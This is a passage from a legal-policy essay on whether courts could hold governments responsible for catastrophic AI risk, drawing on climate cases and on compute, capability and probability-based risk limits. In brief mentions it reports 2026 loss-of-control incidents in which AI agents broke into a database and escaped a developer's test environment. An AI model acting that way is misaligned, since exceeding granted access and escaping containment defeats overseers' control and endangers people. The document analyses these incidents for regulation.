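Some researchers think courts and governments should ignore all these numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that there is no sound way to calculate the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers estimate risks from many past cases, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested theory. There are no past cases of extinction from AI and no such theory to predict it, and nobody can check whether a person is good at forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to build defences, as they did with earlier technologies. Yann LeCun, a leading AI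 researcher, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

These objections are serious, and a court should not treat the sceptics as a fringe. The AI Impacts survey also found that about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. AI's rapid progress since then weakens doubts about its capabilities more than it weakens the objection to the numbers.

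If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, the government cannot prove that the risk is small either, so the result would depend on who must prove what. Claimants would lose if they had to establish a definite threat, as Lliuya had to, but they might win if they could invoke the German constitutional court's passage on apocalyptic harm, because experts who cannot estimate a risk have not ruled it out. A survey is useful in that argument even if its percentages are unreliable, because it shows that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers.

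### Developers' statements and the incidents of 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Together with Amodei's 25% estimate and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable harm, this would help prove that developers knew of the risk. But the knowledge requirement in the *Osman* test concerns the state, so a claimant suing a government would need to show that officials had received these warnings or could not have missed them. Public statements by the British and American governments would be more direct evidence of what officials knew.

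None of these admissions establishes how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei's figure covers AI going very badly in general, and he has not published a calculation that an expert witness could check. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every serious risk, because investors may sue over any they omit. The filing shows that Anthropic thought the danger worth disclosing, but a warning that something may happen does not specify how likely it is.

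People also disagree about how sincere the developers' warnings are. A warning is usually more believable when it could cost the speaker money, as these could if they led to strict regulation. Sceptics reply that claiming to build something powerful enough to end the world is also good advertising. A judge could ask why a government accepted the companies' account of AI's benefits but ignored their account of its dangers, without deciding whether the companies are sincere.

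The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they happened. A government can no longer describe the risk of developers losing control of their agents as purely theoretical. The incidents also support a forecast that similar failures will continue unless developers improve their safeguards, and courts often accept that kind of inference from repeated events.

The inference to extinction is much weaker. The experts in *Lliuya* could estimate the chance of a 20-metre wave from smaller ones because all the waves came from the same physical process. Nobody has shown that an agent breaking into a database and an AI system killing everyone are small and large versions of the same thing. Killing everyone would require abilities that the agents in these incidents did not show, and many human defences would also have to fail. A claimant could use the incidents to prove a real and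 fairly immediate danger of serious cyberattacks, but would need the expert evidence to argue that the danger might become far worse.

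## Carbon budgets and the missing number for AI risk

Even if a claimant proves that frontier AI is dangerous, the judge must still decide how much danger the law allows and whether the government has allowed more. Climate claimants can often use a carbon budget to answer these questions. Nobody has yet produced the equivalent for AI, a risk budget that would set a measurable limit on catastrophic risk, which governments could divide among states or developers.

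### How a carbon budget works

Global temperature rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, as the Dutch judges noted in *Urgenda*, because much of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions.

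Their calculation for 1.5°C starts from the average human-caused warming over 2016–2025, which was 1.24°C. They expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes emitted from the middle of that decade onward. People had emitted 213 billion of that by the end of 2025, and the researchers subtract another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, they report that about 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so this budget would last a little over three years.

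Depending on how far countries cut methane and other emissions, the figure could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the whole remaining budget. Estimates have also fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's last full assessment. About 250 billion of that is due to new emissions, and the rest is mostly due to better models and newer temperature data.

A carbon budget also includes a decision about how much risk to accept. Courts and governments often use budgets that give a 67% chance of staying below the temperature limit, and so accept a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. Few people would accept those odds of human extinction, so an AI ceiling would have to use much smaller probabilities, which are harder to estimate.

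### *Neubauer v. Germany*

Germany's Climate Act of December 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly emission limits for each sector until then and required the government to set later ones in 2025. Young Germans and other residents complained that this was too little, as did people in Bangladesh and Nepal. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) partly upheld the complaints of those living in Germany.

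The Act itself adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, so the judges did not have to choose a temperature limit. The IPCC had estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes and still have a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 1,170 billion tonnes for 2°C. An expert council that advises the German government chose a limit of 1.75°C. It gave Germany 1.1% of the global budget, equal to its share of the world's population, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.

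The court compared this figure with the emissions the Act allowed up to 2030. The yearly amounts totalled about 7 billion tonnes, but they included methane and other gases. Carbon dioxide made up about 88% of German emissions, so the Act allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes of it. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes after 2030, barely enough for another year at the rate of emissions expected by then.

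The court found no breach of the state's duty to protect life or of its constitutional duty to protect the environment. It considered the council's figure of 6.7 billion tonnes too uncertain to be an exact benchmark, and the Act would in any case nearly exhaust that budget without exceeding it. The IPCC had said that uncertainty about how the climate responds could move the global budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, and uncertainty about past warming by another 250 billion. Germany's share was also open to argument, because population is not the only fair way to divide a budget. Some complainants put the German budget at 3.465 billion tonnes, about half the council's figure.

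The complainants won with an argument about freedom. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, directly or indirectly. The constitution gives climate protection more weight as the budget runs out, so the state will have to restrict these activities even if people have no alternatives. Each tonne the state allows today brings those restrictions closer and is hard to remove from the atmosphere later. The judges therefore treated the emissions allowed before 2030 as already affecting the complainants' later freedom. They held that one generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next with a drastic burden.

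The court accepted this argument despite uncertainty about the budget. The true figure might be smaller or larger than 6.7 billion tonnes, so there was a serious risk of harsh restrictions after 2030, and the state had to reduce that risk by planning ahead. The court left the amounts up to 2030 in force and gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to legislate for the years after. Parliament amended the Act within months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

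German campaigners still use the argument. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* describes a newer case by Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, who say that later changes to the Act do not comply with the ruling. On 30 November 2026 the environmental group BUND announced a constitutional complaint against a law on carbon capture and storage, again relying on rights to freedom.

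### What judges do with the number

A carbon budget helps a court in four ways:

- **Measuring conduct.** Judges can add up the emissions that a law permits and compare the total with the budget, without assessing every power station and car.
- **Assigning shares.** A global limit becomes a national one. People can dispute the method, but population and past emissions are both on record.
- **Dating the breach.** The German court could see that the council's budget would run out soon after 2030, while there was still time to change course.
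- **Limiting the order.** A court can require a state to plan within a total and leave it to decide which activities to cut. Everyone can later check whether it has complied.

A risk budget for AI would need a quantity that outsiders can measure and a known link between that quantity and harm to work like a carbon budget. Governments would also have to agree on a ceiling and a rule for sharing it. Climate claimants get the quantity and its link to harm from physics and the ceiling from the Paris Agreement, and only the sharing rule is seriously disputed. For AI, the main candidates for the quantity are the computing power used in training, the abilities of the finished model, and the probability of a catastrophe.

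### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked the order.

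Compute is attractive to a court because it is a physical quantity that a developer can estimate before training starts. It is also the only candidate for which legislatures have adopted specific figures.

But developers are allowed to exceed these figures and then train larger models. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had passed the EU threshold by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. A claimant could use the thresholds to identify which developers a government should supervise, but not to show that any of them had trained too large a model.

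Compute is also only loosely linked to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warns against using training compute alone. It says compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it does not account for how people distribute and use a model. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models over time.

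A developer can also give a model more computing power after training, while it works on a task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times as much computing power during use. He adds that older models may be unable to make good use of that much extra computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the American order covered computing power during use. More dangerous systems could therefore appear even if a government enforced a training limit perfectly.

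*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report, and that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover many ordinary ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a stated amount of computation. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The strictest would ban models that the EU does not presume to pose systemic risk, while the most lenient would allow training runs a thousand times larger. No government has adopted any of these limits, so a judge would have no agreed range to rely on like the 25–40%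 in *Urgenda*.

A ceiling on each training run would also be hard to turn into a budget. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it and however many sources it comes from, but a hundred small models might be harmless when one large model trained with the same total compute was dangerous. A country's share of the world's compute would therefore be a poor measure of the risk it was creating.

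### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are closer to the harm. They describe something a model can do, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, and specify what the developer will do if a model reaches that point. Sixteen developers made frontier AI safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies.

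Some thresholds have consequences that a judge could easily understand. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a three-level scale from Meta's framework. Meta would release a moderate-risk model, withhold a high-risk one and stop developing a critical-risk one. If a company crossed its own threshold and carried on, that would give a claimant much better evidence of carelessness than a general warning about AI would.

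Many of the thresholds are too vague for this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, gives the example of "meaningful uplift", or real help to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real danger, but nobody has given it a number that would let different people enforce it consistently. Meta's scale depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a company could argue that its model is acceptable because a rival's provides the same help.

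*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while the total danger keeps growing. A court hearing a climate case would make the same mistake if it compared each year's emissions with the previous year's and never added them up.

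Developers also write these policies themselves and can change them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the median score was 18%. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that they fail to meet the basic standards of a mature industry such as nuclear power. MIRI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, so a defendant would question its neutrality, but this criticism does not depend on its view of extinction risk. A claimant could use the criticism to argue that a government should not let the companies set the thresholds.

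Even a precise capability threshold could not be divided among countries like a carbon budget. Germany can be allotted 1.1% of the world's remaining emissions, but the ability to design a pathogen cannot be split into national shares. A developer can use the threshold to decide when to stop, and a court could enforce it as a rule about one model, but it does not measure the combined risk that a country's developers have created.

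### Probability ceilings from other industries

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set limits on the probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

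*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends a similar approach for AI, in which a risk tolerance would combine the severity of a harm with its probability over a period of time. Severity is hard to quantify, but the tolerance could describe a scenario in words and attach a probability to it. Regulators should set the level through a democratic process, but in February 2025 none was doing so, and no developer had explicitly set its own tolerance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should include a margin of safety, because people may misjudge both the risk and how well safeguards work.

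A probability ceiling is in principle the best match for a carbon budget, because it concerns the harm directly and people can add small probabilities and divide the total. The British figures would also help a claimant. The median expert's 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the unacceptable level but about fifty times the level they call broadly acceptable.

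This comparison is fair from one person's point of view, because each person's chance of dying in an event that kills everyone equals the chance of the event. If anything, it favours the developers, because regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that would kill many people at once.

The government would object that the AI figures are only opinions, whereas engineers can test the parts of a reactor or aircraft and compare the results with decades of operation. But a regulator would not license a nuclear operator who said that nobody could calculate the risk.

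The total risk that a limit permits also depends on its unit. Aviation regulators count flight-hours because each flight exposes its own passengers to danger. If people used AI systems for a billion hours a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one every day. With a limit for each training run or each company, the total permitted risk would rise with every new run or company. A yearly ceiling for the whole industry avoids these problems, but someone would have to divide it among companies.

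### Dividing a risk budget among five developers

Suppose a parliament adopted the upper British nuclear limit for all frontier AI, capping the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and divided it equally among five developers. Each could then create a risk of no more than 1 in 50,000 a year. The table shows what would follow from different expert estimates of the risk from these five companies.

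| Estimated yearly risk from each developer | Combined yearly risk | Part of the ceiling used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 5% | All five may continue, and there is room for 95 more |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | All five may continue, but none may add any risk |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 200 | About 5,000% | Even one developer alone would exceed the whole ceiling tenfold |

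The highest and lowest estimates differ a thousandfold, even though the companies are the same in both. A claim against the state would easily fail under the lowest estimate, while under the highest, each developer would have to cut its risk by 98% to return to its share. A gap this large is realistic, because informed people disagree at least that much about the chance of catastrophe this century. It is the difference between an estimate of 10% and one of 0.01%.

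The uncertainty in *Neubauer* was far smaller. The emissions allowed under the Act would have used just over 90% of the council's budget by 2030. That share would have been about 46% if the true budget were twice as large, and nearly 180% under the complainants' smaller budget. The judges considered even this range too wide to set an exact benchmark. In *Shell*, the Dutch appeal judges refused to choose between expert figures that differed by less than a factor of two.

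A stricter ceiling would make the estimates matter less. If parliament chose the lower British limit of 1 in a million a year, the five developers would exceed it fivefold even on the lowest estimate in the table. A claimant could then win without settling the dispute between those experts. But the choice of ceiling would have decided the case, and how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits is a political question. The German judges could avoid that choice because parliament had adopted a temperature limit before the case began.

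Sharing the ceiling would be just as contentious. Equal shares would give a small company the same allowance as a large one. Shares based on compute would give the largest allowance to whoever had built the largest data centres, however carelessly. If governments divided the ceiling by population, as the German council did with carbon, the United States would receive about 4% of it, or a risk of 1 in 250,000 a year, although most leading developers are there. A country with no developers could use its allowance only by selling it, if sales were permitted.

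Adding the risks, as the table does, also assumes that each company's risk is separate from the others'. But a developer that releases a model early may push its rivals to hurry, and one that shares a safety technique may make all of them safer.

### Later freedom without a budget

Someone suing over AI might try to use the winning argument from *Neubauer* without a number like the carbon budget. They could argue that if a state lets companies build ever more powerful systems with few controls, it may later have to act suddenly. After a serious incident, it might shut down services that hospitals and businesses depend on, seize data centres or monitor everyone who uses advanced chips. On this argument, modest rules today would protect people's freedom as well as their lives.

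This argument is sensible as policy. Like emissions, some steps in AI development are hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy and the state cannot recall them. The longer people rely on a system, the more they lose if the state has to switch it off.

A claim about AI risk modelled on the carbon-budget argument would probably fail in Germany. In January 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear eleven complaints by young people, some against the climate laws of individual German states and others against states that had set no path for cutting emissions. The court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022) explains that the argument works only if the legislature is bound by a "roughly recognisable emissions budget". German law set no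 such budgets for individual states, so the emissions they allowed did not legally commit them to particular restrictions later. The complainants could not rely on the national budget instead.

An AI claimant is in a weaker position than those young people, because AI has no national or global risk budget either. In *Neubauer*, the later restrictions followed from the constitution's duty to protect the natural foundations of life, the Act's temperature limit and the physics of warming. No comparable rule requires the state to restrict AI once total risk reaches a certain level. A government could argue that better safety research may make harsh restrictions unnecessary, whereas nobody expects past emissions to become harmless. It could add that strict rules would limit developers' and users' freedom now to prevent a later loss that may never come.

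The court asked for only a rough figure, so the argument might succeed after all if a legislature adopted even a crude ceiling. Suppose EU law banned training runs above 10^27 operations when the largest runs used 10^26. If compute kept doubling every six months, developers would reach the limit in about twenty months. Companies and users could then argue, much as the young Germans did, that the state had to prepare them for a restriction it had already made inevitable. This would support a claim for planning and fair notice, but the people best placed to bring it would be those who wanted to keep using AI.

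Without such a ceiling, a claimant in Germany would have to rely on the state's duty to protect life. That part of the claim failed in *Neubauer*, even though the judges had a carbon budget and accepted that climate change was dangerous. The court finds a breach of this duty only if the state has taken no protective measures, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or well short of what protection requires. Germany could point to the AI Act, so the claimant would have to persuade the court that rules with no limit on total risk fall into one of those categories.

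## Claims that need no number

A claimant who cannot say how much AI risk the law allows can instead complain that the government has never set a limit. The breach would then be the state's failure to set a standard, assess the danger or inform the public. The main authority for this approach is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), which a group of older Swiss women won at the European Court of Human Rights.

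### *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. In November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to cut the country's emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and to 50% below by 2030. The authorities held that the women had no standing, and two Swiss courts agreed. One court said climate change did not particularly affect the women, and the other said there was still time to prevent dangerous warming. Neither court examined whether the association itself could sue.

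The association and the four women complained to the European Court of Human Rights in November 2020. One of the four had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015, and she died before the court ruled. The others had heart or lung conditions.

Switzerland had a poor record to defend. A 2011 law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although the government had reported in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut 25–40%. Between 2013 and 2020, emissions averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a stricter law in 2021, so parliament passed a stopgap that ran until 2024. A newer Climate Act aimed for net-zero emissions by 2050, but it left the measures for later and its interim targets began in 2031, so no law covered the years from 2025 to 2030.

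Switzerland had also never set a carbon budget. The government said no established method existed for calculating a country's share. The judges replied that the German court in *Neubauer* had already rejected that argument, and they doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively "without quantifying, through a carbon budget or otherwise" what it would allow. The association estimated that Switzerland would use up an equal per-person share by about 2034. The judges noted this estimate but did not adopt it or any other figure. They found a breach because Switzerland had set no figure of its own, had left gaps in its law and had missed its earlier target.

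In *Urgenda* the claimants had to justify a 25% cut in emissions, and in the Shell case they lost because they could not justify a 45% cut. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* Switzerland's failure to set a national carbon budget counted against it. No government has said how much catastrophic risk from AI it will accept, so a claimant could argue that every government is in Switzerland's position. Switzerland replied that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget, and a government could make a similar argument much more convincingly about AI risk. Experts had already calculated national carbon budgets, whereas their estimates of AI risk can differ a thousandfold.

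### Why the association could sue and the women could not

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, individuals can complain about a policy only if it affects them personally and directly, not on behalf of the general public. For climate change, the European Court of Human Rights set an "especially high" threshold, which requires intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for individual protection. The women who brought the case did not meet it. The judges accepted that heatwaves had made their lives worse, but found that none of them had a critical condition that reasonable precautions could not relieve.

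An association can bring a climate case if it meets three conditions:

- It is lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there.
- Its purposes include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people against climate change.
- It is genuinely qualified to represent people who face specific threats from climate change.

The association does not have to show that any of its members could have sued alone. The court reasoned that climate cases are complex and expensive, that the harm may be irreversible, and that the people who will suffer most have little say in today's decisions. It also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to courts. According to Stibbe's *European Court of Human Rights rules in landmark case*, the dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had in effect allowed the public-interest complaints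 that the European Convention on Human Rights excludes.

An individual complaining about extinction from AI would almost certainly fail this test, because the danger threatens everyone and nobody could show unusually intense exposure. An association would have a better chance, but the court created its exception for associations only for climate change. The arguments about cost and irreversible harm apply to AI too, but the Aarhus Convention covers only environmental matters, and the argument about people with no say is weaker if the catastrophe might come while today's voters are alive. A claimant could avoid the problem by winning in a national court with more generous rules, as Urgenda did.

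The European Court of Human Rights also found unanimously that Switzerland had breached the right of access to a court, because Swiss judges had not engaged seriously with the association's claim or the scientific evidence (press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). An AI safety group could cite this ruling if a court in Europe dismissed its claim without considering the evidence. The group would first need an arguable right under national law, such as a constitutional right to life.

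### Private life and the right to life

The association relied on Article 2 (life) and Article 8 (private and family life). The judges accepted that a climate complaint could fall under Article 2, since heatwaves had caused tens of thousands of early deaths in Europe since 2000. But they found it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's own failures had consequences serious enough to threaten life. They left the point undecided because Article 8 clearly applied and a state's duties under the two articles are largely the same. The vote on Article 8 was sixteen to one.

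Article 8 covers serious harm to health, well-being and quality of life, and a sufficiently severe risk of such harm. A claimant can therefore rely on it without proving a real and imminent risk of death, which would be the hardest part of an AI case under Article 2. The claim could begin with AI agents that break into medical records or disable a hospital's computers, and ask for controls that would also reduce the risk of extinction. But a court might deal only with the smaller harms and require nothing that addresses extinction.

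### What the court expects of a state

States have a narrow margin of appreciation over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but a wide one over how to reach those goals. The judges decide whether a state has stayed within its margin by looking at five things it should do about emissions. They assess these together, so one failure does not necessarily put the state in breach. The state must also protect people from the worst effects of warming, publish the information they need to judge the danger, and take their views into account.

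The court's approach to causation also helps claimants. Switzerland argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The judges answered that a claimant need only show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome" or of reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it. This test is much easier to meet than the American redressability rule that Hunt failed. A government without a frontier developer could still argue that nothing it did would have a real prospect of preventing an AI catastrophe.

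### *Tătar v. Romania*

The duties to assess and disclose danger are older than the climate cases. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived 100 metres from a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, that used sodium cyanide. In 2000 a dam broke and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water, according to ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009). The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) says Hungary estimated that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. The Romanian government then issued new permits and let the company keep storing chemicals in the same reservoir. Vasile Tătar asked the authorities to withdraw the company's licence, but they dismissed his complaints.

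The father believed that the pollution had given his son asthma. The European Court of Human Rights did not consider this proved, but still found unanimously that Romania had breached Article 8. A serious risk to the family's health was enough to create a duty. According to InforMEA's summary, the state had to assess the risk when it granted the permit and again after the accident.

The European Court of Human Rights recorded that Romania had an official assessment from 1993 and others that preceded the licences of 2000 and 2001. A state can therefore breach the duty even if it has an assessment on file. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court cited *Tătar* again when it discussed public access to the conclusions of such studies.

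Like the dam failure, the escape of AI agents from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 was an accident that showed the hazard was real. A claimant could ask whether the government reassessed the danger afterwards and told the public what it found. But Romania had granted a permit, whereas developers generally need no permit to train a model, so there may be no official decision to challenge. The claimant would then have to argue that the lack of a permit system was itself the failure, using the duty to license dangerous activities that the court recognised in the landfill case.

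### The list rewritten for AI

The first five rows of this table adapt the court's list on emissions. The last three adapt its other requirements.

| What a state must do about climate change | Version for frontier AI | Does it assume a carbon budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions allowed until then | State in law how much catastrophic risk is unacceptable, and from what date | Yes. The nearest substitute is a list of banned capabilities or compulsory safeguards |
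| Set interim targets that can achieve the overall goal | Specify the safeguards developers need before each step up in capability | Partly. A state can set the steps, but cannot show that together they keep total risk low enough |
| Provide evidence that it is meeting the targets | Publish independent tests and audits of developers | No, but auditors need a clear rule to check against |
| Keep the targets up to date with the best evidence | Review the rules regularly and after serious incidents | No |
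| Act in good time, appropriately and consistently | Have rules in force before dangerous capabilities arrive | No |
| Protect people from the worst effects | Prepare hospitals, power grids and emergency services | No |
| Give the public the information it needs to judge the danger | Publish risk assessments and incident reports, without details that would help attackers | No |
| Take the public's views into account | Consult people before setting the rules | No |

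Most of the list works without a carbon budget, but the first item contributed heavily to Switzerland's defeat. The court allowed a state to use "another equivalent method of quantification" instead of a budget, though it still expects a quantity. A yearly probability ceiling would be one, but nobody can measure whether developers are below it, and compute thresholds do not limit the total risk.

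A claimant would do better to build the case on disclosure, auditing and preparation. A judge doesn't need to decide how likely extinction is to see whether a government has published an assessment or an emergency plan.

### How existing AI laws measure up

The EU's AI Act satisfies much of the list. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

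The Act is weakest on the first item because it sets no limit on acceptable systemic risk. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers are expected to define how much they will accept. The Act also gives the public limited information, because developers send their full safety reports to the Commission and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A claimant could also challenge weak enforcement, since the European Court of Human Rights requires states to apply their rules effectively. But the Commission's powers are only a few months old, and a judge would probably give it more time.

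California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar plans, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits.

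These American laws cover disclosure fairly well, and the Illinois audits come close to the evidence of compliance that the Strasbourg court wants. But the laws mostly require a developer to write and publish a safety plan, without setting a maximum level of risk. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan allows far too much risk.

At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary accord, the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* said that targets belong in binding national rules, so they would probably give such an accord little weight. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none is law, and Switzerland's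 promise to adopt climate measures "in good time" did not prevent the ruling against it in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

### Which governments are most exposed

The European Convention does not bind the US federal government, so no claimant can enforce the list against it. Judged by the list alone, however, the federal government looks most exposed, because it hosts most of the leading developers and has no binding law on catastrophic risk from their models. The list does not bind California, New York or Illinois either, though their laws would give them more to say in their defence.

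Of the countries that the Convention does bind, Britain is probably the most exposed. It hosts Google DeepMind and has acknowledged the risk of extinction, but appears to have no law requiring frontier developers to assess or limit that risk. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, and a claimant could compare the delay since then with Switzerland's. The government's best defence is its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and publishes research on them. This is serious assessment work, but developers give the institute access voluntarily.

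EU members are less exposed because they can rely on the AI Act. France, for example, could argue that it has joined a binding system with tests, incident reports and large fines. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, cannot rely on the Act in the same way, but it has no leading developer to control.

### Whether the ruling extends beyond climate change

A government would point out that the court designed its approach for climate change alone. The judges said they could not simply apply their earlier environmental rulings, because greenhouse gases come from countless sources, including ordinary activities such as farming and transport. Carbon dioxide is not toxic at normal concentrations and does harm only through a long chain of effects. No measure limited to one place or industry can stop climate change. The government would argue that a ruling on such an unusual problem gives courts little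 guidance on AI.

Frontier AI does not share most of these features. A few companies develop it in known places, and a state can impose safeguards on them directly. This makes it closer to the cyanide plant, so a claimant could rely on *Tătar* and the landfill case without asking the court to extend its climate ruling. But the people at risk in those cases lived near the hazard and were easy to identify, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect anyone. The claimant would therefore need the older cases to establish the duty and *KlimaSeniorinnen* to obtain standing. The court has not yet had to consider that combination.

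States would probably also have more discretion over AI. The court narrowed their margin on climate goals partly because they had already committed to carbon neutrality, and they have made no equivalent commitment on AI. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights. This would support a claim that a state had failed to assess those risks, but the treaty sets no level of acceptable risk.

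Some critics think the court went too far even on climate change. UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025) argues that the court failed to recognise Switzerland's margin of appreciation. Judges who have faced that criticism may hesitate to extend the ruling to a danger that scientists dispute.

### How little might satisfy the duty

A win could also change very little. The court declared that Switzerland had breached the Convention but did not tell it which measures to adopt. It ordered the government to pay €80,000 in costs and left the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, to supervise compliance. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that Switzerland paid on time but said its climate policy already met the court's requirements.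 The government relied largely on laws that pre-dated the ruling.

The Committee accepted much of this. In September 2025 the Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025) welcomed the new legal framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The association wanted more, and Anliker (2026) says in *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* that it had shown how to calculate a fair national budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

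The Committee had invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the government said it would not create one. In December the Committee kept the case open. It saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked how the country would meet it. The next review is due by December 2027, according to *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (Ziegler, 2026).

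A government that lost an AI case could respond in the same way. It might pass a short law requiring developers to keep catastrophic risk "as low as reasonably possible", then publish an assessment and call that its chosen method. An EU member might say that the AI Act already did this. *Tătar* gives claimants some protection against an empty assessment, because Romania lost despite its studies, but a judge who cannot measure AI risk would struggle to find an assessment inadequate.

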